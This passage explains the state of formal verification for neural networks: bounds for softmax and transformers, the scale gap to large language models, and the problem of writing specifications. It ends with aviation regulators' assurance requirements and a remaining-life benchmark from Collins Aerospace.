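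Softmax is also hard to handle. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) explain in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that ordinary zonotopes can't represent its effect precisely. A more expressive kind adds linear constraints and 0/1 variables, but computing its bounds normally requires a mixed-integer solver, which can take exponential time. They instead use Lagrangian duality, which can give valid bounds without solving the exact problem.

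The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition show how far verification has come. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Their designers replaced layer normalization, which rescales values by an amount that depends on the input, with a version whose scale is fixed after training. Even so, the best confirmed result was the 123 proofs out of 200 mentioned earlier. Here are the two networks' sizes beside those of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020:

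| | Competition transformers | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 68,000–76,000 | 175 billion |
| Layers | 2 or 3 | 96 |
| Attention heads (parallel copies of attention) per layer | 3 | 96 |

GPT-3 has over two million times as many parameters, and some current models have a trillion or more. In 2026, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, who also developed CLAD, released ZonoGPT, a method they describe in the paper's subtitle as a step "towards" verifying large GPT models.

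Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that standard implementations of interval bounds and CROWN have to fit all the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on one graphics processor. At two bytes each, GPT-3's weights alone take 350 gigabytes, while the processors most competitors used have 24. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two methods from the training of large models to spread this data over several processors. However, more memory doesn't make the bounds tighter, and the errors can grow with every layer.

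A language model also writes by repeatedly adding a word and processing the result, so proving something about a whole answer means reasoning about a loop. For now, it is more practical to verify a small classifier that screens what users send to a large model, as safeNLP's designers suggest, although this leaves the large model itself unverified.

### Are specifications now the bottleneck?

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field has concentrated on faster algorithms and neglected the languages and tools around them. Local robustness can be stated in one line of mathematics, but they report that the VNN-LIB 1.0 file for a small image classifier runs to a couple of thousand lines. Users also have to negate the property by hand. If a user joins the conditions for the rival classes B and C with "and" instead of "or", the verifier searches only for inputs where both score at least as high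 as A, and it may report a proof for a network that often confuses A with B.

Another risk is a mistake in converting units. Engineers think in feet and degrees, but a network usually receives rescaled numbers, and a conversion error leads to a proof about the wrong situations. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore want the proof to have three linked parts. The first shows that the network has a property stated in the rescaled numbers, the second that this implies a property in real units, and the third that the whole system is then safe.

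Two existing languages cover some of this. CAISAR can send one specification to many different verifiers. Vehicle works with fewer verifiers, but it can turn one specification into a training loss, a query for a verifier and a statement in Agda for proofs about the larger system. This prevents developers from training a network for one property and verifying a slightly different one. Cordeiro and colleagues list five features that tools should have: a precise meaning for specifications, support for conversions such as unit conversions, guarantees about the deployed software, proof certificates and a link to training. They found no tool with all five, and α,β-CROWN had none.

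Several of the researchers making this argument develop Vehicle, CAISAR or other tools they discuss. Sasaki and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, make a similar point about their control tasks, whose specifications are still plain text files. A standard format would make it easier for new tools to take part. Specifications may well be the main problem for small networks, where the best verifiers settle nearly every query. But for transformers, binarized networks and long control loops, the algorithms still fail on many properties that are easy to state.

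### What aviation authorities want

Aviation particularly needs good specifications because manufacturers must convince a regulator before they can use a new system. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a report called *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Learning assurance is EASA's term for evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a system that learns from data.

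Collins Aerospace also supplied a benchmark for the verifier competition, about networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The company cites ForMuLA for the view that checking a trained network's correctness and robustness is crucial to showing that it has no unintended functions. The benchmark has three kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** the estimate changes little if between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
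- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the right direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20% from a recorded case.
- **If-then rules:** if the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

Seven verifiers settled all 62 queries, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. The networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters, about as many as the competition's transformers or a few times more, but they contain only convolutions, ordinary layers and ReLUs.

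In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA also asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that it performs properly under them. Small boxes around recorded flights cover very little of those conditions. The if-then rules come closer to covering them, because an engineer can base the rules' ranges on what the part will experience in service.
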